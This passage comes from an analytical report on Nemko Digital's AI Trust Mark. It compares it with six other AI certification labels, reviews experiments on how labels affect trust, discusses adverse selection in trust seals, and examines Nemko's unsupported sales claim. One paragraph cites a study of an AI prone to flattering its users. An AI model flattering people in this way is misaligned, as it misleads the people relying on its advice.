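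Nemko's other evidence of demand is the June 2025 poll, in which 93% of respondents chose regulatory alignment. The poll cannot support Nemko Digital's written conclusion that this "validates the market need" for structured approaches to AI governance. It asked why respondents' organisations would seek an AI Trust Mark and offered five reasons, with no option for those who did not want one. The respondents had signed up for a webinar about the mark, and Beck had just spent several minutes explaining its benefits, including regulatory alignment. The 93% figure could also have come from as few as 14 votes.

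The poll suggests that this audience hoped to get something different from the mark than Samsung apparently did. According to Nemko Digital's April 2026 slides, Samsung wanted a competitive advantage and a way to show the market that responsible AI was central to its strategy. The mark suits Samsung's aims better, because a company can advertise a voluntary certificate immediately but cannot substitute it for a legally required assessment.

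## How the mark compares with other AI labels, and what labels achieve

Several labels that compete with the AI Trust Mark assess how AI models perform, which Nemko left out of its 2025 assessments. The Swiss Digital Trust Label also publishes every criterion. Experiments on AI labels have had mixed results. People often say they trust a labelled system more, but in one experiment a certificate did not significantly change how much money participants would let an AI invest. Nemko tells customers that a trust mark can raise sales by 10–15%, without citing its evidence.

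### Six other schemes

KSA's AI+ is the label most closely connected to the AI Trust Mark, since KSA is Nemko's partner and Samsung's remote service holds both certificates. According to a May 2021 LG Electronics press release, AI+ is based on two software quality standards (ISO/IEC 25023 and 25051) and the quality management standard ISO 9001. AI+ is well established among Korean appliance makers. LG had 14 certified products and services in 2021, including two features of its smart-home app, and Digital Today reported that Samsung held 17 AI+ certificates in March 2026.

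BSI's AI Performance Mark of Trust covers AI models and their training data. One holder is the technology company iVolution, which received the mark for its product LAIM (BSI, *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark*, 2026).

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing company, developed its TRUSTED AI scheme with a software research centre and Johannes Kepler University Linz. Its press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), describes an assessment of performance figures, robustness, secure software development and data protection. The partners' joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, also helps companies prepare for certification, which raises a question about TÜV AUSTRIA's independence similar to the one about Nemko's. The release mentions many projects but no customers.

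The German company TÜV SÜD designed its test mark for systems that have almost no obligations under the AI Act. In September 2025 it named the first two uses: algorithms that make automatic sliding doors waste less energy, and autonomous vehicles that move goods inside factories and warehouses. TÜV SÜD awards the same mark for every application but uses a different test programme for each.

The Swiss Digital Trust Label covers a whole digital service, whether or not it uses AI. According to the OECD's *Digital Trust Label*, a non-profit foundation, the Swiss Digital Initiative, leads the scheme, and external auditors check applicants. *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) sets out all 43 criteria. One criterion requires a provider to have ways to assess the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms, and to let users ask for a person to review an output. The Swiss criteria are public, whereas Nemko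 gives its full criteria only to applicants.

In the table, "not stated" means that the operator's announcement (or, for AI+, the accounts of its customers) leaves the point open.

| Scheme | What it certifies | Model testing | Public criteria | Auditor | Named holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Trust Mark | An AI system or product | No, under the 2025 scope | Headings and short descriptions | Nemko, with KSA for Samsung | Samsung |
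| AI+ | AI products and services | Covers model performance; method not stated | Underlying standards only | KSA | Samsung, LG |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's AI management system | No | Yes, in a standard on sale | Certification bodies, including KSA | Hanwha Vision, among others |
| AI Performance Mark of Trust | AI models and datasets | Yes | Types of metric only | BSI | iVolution |
| TRUSTED AI | An AI system for a defined use | Yes | Topics only | TÜV AUSTRIA | Not stated |
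| Test mark for low-risk AI | A low-risk AI system | Application-specific tests; depth not stated | Topics only | TÜV SÜD | Not stated |
| Digital Trust Label | A digital service | Checks that the provider assesses its own algorithms | Yes, all 43 | External auditing companies | Not stated |

### Certifying a company or a product

In February 2026 the Korean Standards Association (KSA) certified the AI management system of Hanwha Vision, a South Korean maker of surveillance cameras. The certificate (KSA, 2026) covers the design, development and servicing of 15 functions, including face recognition, sound classification and privacy masking. It runs for three years, with a surveillance audit due in January 2027. It "does not authorize the labelling of products or services."

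The restriction makes sense. A logo on the box would suggest that someone had checked the camera, but two cameras from the same well-managed company can differ in how often they misidentify a face.

A company that wants a logo for a product needs a scheme like Nemko's, although such a scheme covers less. Hanwha Vision's single certificate covers 15 functions, but a company with several different AI products would have to put each through Nemko's assessment or add it later. In return, the buyer learns that the company applied its processes to the product on sale. KSA's certificate has the advantage that the Korea Accreditation Board has accredited KSA to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

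The AI Trust Mark is based mainly on documents and interviews, so a buyer who sees it on a camera could draw the same wrong conclusion that KSA's wording is meant to prevent. This has happened with other seals. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but consumers took it as a sign of good products.

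### Checking processes or testing models

A certification scheme can combine both kinds of evidence. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a scheme the researchers developed with CertX, a certification company. It accepts processes, documents and the results of technical methods as proof, and the researchers selected 95 such methods. For reliability, an applicant has to choose performance metrics, justify them and define the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data. An assessor could check all of this on paper, but someone has to run the model to find out whether a slight change to an image makes the model misread it.

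Testing a model costs the applicant more than an interview does. The applicant has to give the tester access to the model or run the tests under supervision, find test data that resemble real use, and pay specialists. A process assessment mostly takes staff time for writing documents and answering questions. Nemko, BSI and TÜV AUSTRIA do not state fees in their announcements, so the difference in cost is hard to estimate.

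Suppose the maker of a CV-screening tool reports that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters 92% of the time. BSI's service verifies that companies report such metrics accurately, so a buyer would learn that the 92% is correct for the test data. Nemko would check that the company has a sound procedure for measuring agreement and acts on the results. The buyer would then have some reason to expect proper tests of the next version, but would still have to rely on the company's word for the 92%. Neither certificate would show that 92% is good enough, or that it holds for the buyer's own applicants.

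In its announcement, BSI also makes the bolder claim that its mark verifies that systems "are not influenced by AI bias". Confirming a company's bias figures falls far short of showing that there is no bias, and the announcement mentions no maximum that a model must stay under. TÜV AUSTRIA assesses whether a system has the quality required for its intended use, which is more useful to a buyer. But its release doesn't give the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the assessment is.

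Technical tests also cover only what the scheme's designers include. The scheme that Forster and colleagues describe had 95 methods but did not yet cover fairness or data privacy as separate topics.

### How people respond to AI labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Swiss Digital Trust Label on 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if the AI had received it.

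| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

All four increases were statistically significant but modest, since participants still trusted high-stakes AI with the label less than low-stakes AI without it. The design probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. The same people gave both ratings within 15 minutes, with questions about the label in between, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group rated the scenarios twice without hearing about a label.

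The researchers also interviewed 12 people. Some wanted to know how accurate the AI was and feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust", an objection that applies directly to process assessments. They also wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they audit. However, people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) had mixed preferences between self-certification and third-party certification.

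*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which only some participants, chosen at random, saw a label. This avoids the problem of having people rate everything twice. In the first, 128 people recruited mainly through social media considered a fictional AI that screens job applications. The label raised intention to use it by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one did. In the third, with 846 people chosen to represent the UK population, the more detailed label raised intention by only about half a point. This is the most reliable of the three results, and it suggests the earlier samples were unusually receptive. The effect did not differ significantly between high and low stakes, contrary to what Scharowski and colleagues had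 found.

The third experiment also found that people who had seen a labelled system placed less trust in an unlabelled one. If this happened in shops, companies could feel pressure to get a label simply because a competitor had one. But the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a label, and unlabelled products in shops carry no such notice.

Participants in these experiments read that a foundation had awarded the label with the help of an expert panel. A label from a company that charges applicants may be less persuasive. In an experiment reported in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, by Blösser and Weihrauch, consumers approved more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that AI seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution behind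 the seal. Nemko is well known among manufacturers but probably not among consumers.

The experiment by Tausch and colleagues is the closest to a test of the AI Trust Mark. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser should invest. Some had an AI adviser with no certificate, while others had the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a name Germans know from car inspections. The researchers told the second group that certification meant the AI met standards and followed appropriate processes but did not guarantee that it worked correctly, which is close to what Nemko's process assessment can establish.

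The certificate made little difference. Average trust was 3.06 out of 5 with it and 3.16 without. The average investment was €54,454 with it and €51,673 without, and the median was €50,000 in both groups. Differences between the AI advisers were not statistically significant. Participants' trust changed far more when the researchers later told them whether the investment had made or lost money.

The candid description may partly explain why this certificate had less effect than the labels in the other studies. If so, a certifier that clearly explains the limits of its mark will get less publicity value from it.

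People's opinions of an AI can also change without their behaviour changing much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning labels, which differ from certificates, on 2,610 people using an AI prone to flattery. Two of the three labels slightly lowered trust in the AI, but the labels had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people.

### Which companies apply for a seal

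A seal can mislead buyers even if every holder meets its criteria, because companies choose whether to apply. This can lead to what economists call adverse selection, in which companies that customers have reason to doubt are more eager to get a seal than companies with good reputations, which may not need one.

Suppose 100 companies sell AI products and 10 of them are careless. Five of the careless companies apply for a seal, but only 20 of the 90 careful ones do. If the certifier passes everyone, 5 of the 25 holders, or 20%, are careless. That is twice the rate in the whole market, so a buyer would do better to avoid companies with the seal. If the certifier rejects four of the five careless applicants, only 1 of the 21 holders, or about 5%, is careless.

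*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) gives the general rule that a seal is good news only if trustworthy companies receive it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones. In the example, 22% of careful companies receive the seal, so the certifier has to reject at least three of the five careless applicants before buyers can treat the seal as a good sign.

Edelman tested this on about half a million popular websites. The security firm SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman sat, had checked them automatically. Its checks included giving each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installing the site's downloads to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had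 revoked only two certificates in ten years.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. It also said that two of the four offenders Edelman had named were no longer in its programme. The first objection has some merit, because a site can send a lot of email without breaking its privacy policy. But SiteAdvisor applied the same tests to sites without the seal, so harsh ratings alone do not explain why TRUSTe's members did worse. They still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

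A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. Its maximum annual fee was similar to TRUSTe's ($7,000 against $7,999), so the fee probably did not keep bad sites out. However, three sites are too few to prove much. BBBOnLine's advantage was not statistically significant, and among the more complex sites the estimate was unfavourable to BBBOnLine. The programme also had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

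A labelling scheme can have strict criteria and still attract many participants. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites ENERGY STAR, a voluntary government label for products that meet strict limits on energy use. About 1,700 manufacturers take part. But the quality of a company's AI oversight is harder to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use.

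Nemko's process is closer to BBBOnLine's than to TRUSTe's, since assessors interview staff and read records instead of relying on a questionnaire. Letting applicants fix problems before the award does not necessarily weaken the mark, because a careless company may become careful in the process. Whether it does weaken the mark depends on how many applicants fail or give up, a number Nemko does not publish. Samsung is the only named holder, so nobody can yet compare holders with other companies as Edelman did.

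### Nemko's sales figure

Nemko Digital's Samsung case study says that "well-communicated trust marks can contribute to a 10–15% increase in sales performance". It attributes this to experience with comparable certification schemes, but names no scheme, product or study. It also does not explain whether "sales performance" means revenue, units sold or the share of visitors who buy. The figure is not a result from Samsung, and the case study reports no sales data for the remote service or the appliances it monitors.

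A figure of this size is possible. Edelman cites research on price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. The investment experiment doesn't rule it out either. The group with the certified adviser invested about 5% more on average, and given how widely the amounts varied, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 9% fall and a 20% rise. But that range also includes no effect, and decisions about an imaginary inheritance are weak evidence about appliance sales.

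The case study's wording also makes the claim hard to disprove. If a holder's sales do not rise, Nemko can say that the holder did not communicate the mark well. If sales do rise, the cause could be the advertising that accompanied the mark, or product improvements that a company paying for certification may well be making at the same time.

Edelman described a simple test to separate these causes, in which a company shows a seal to a random half of its website's visitors and compares sales between the two halves. Samsung could do this on its appliance pages at little cost. A positive result would support Nemko's sales claim, but it would not show that the certified products were better. TRUSTe also advertised that a customer's registrations had risen after it displayed the seal, at a time when TRUSTe's members were more likely than other sites to be untrustworthy.
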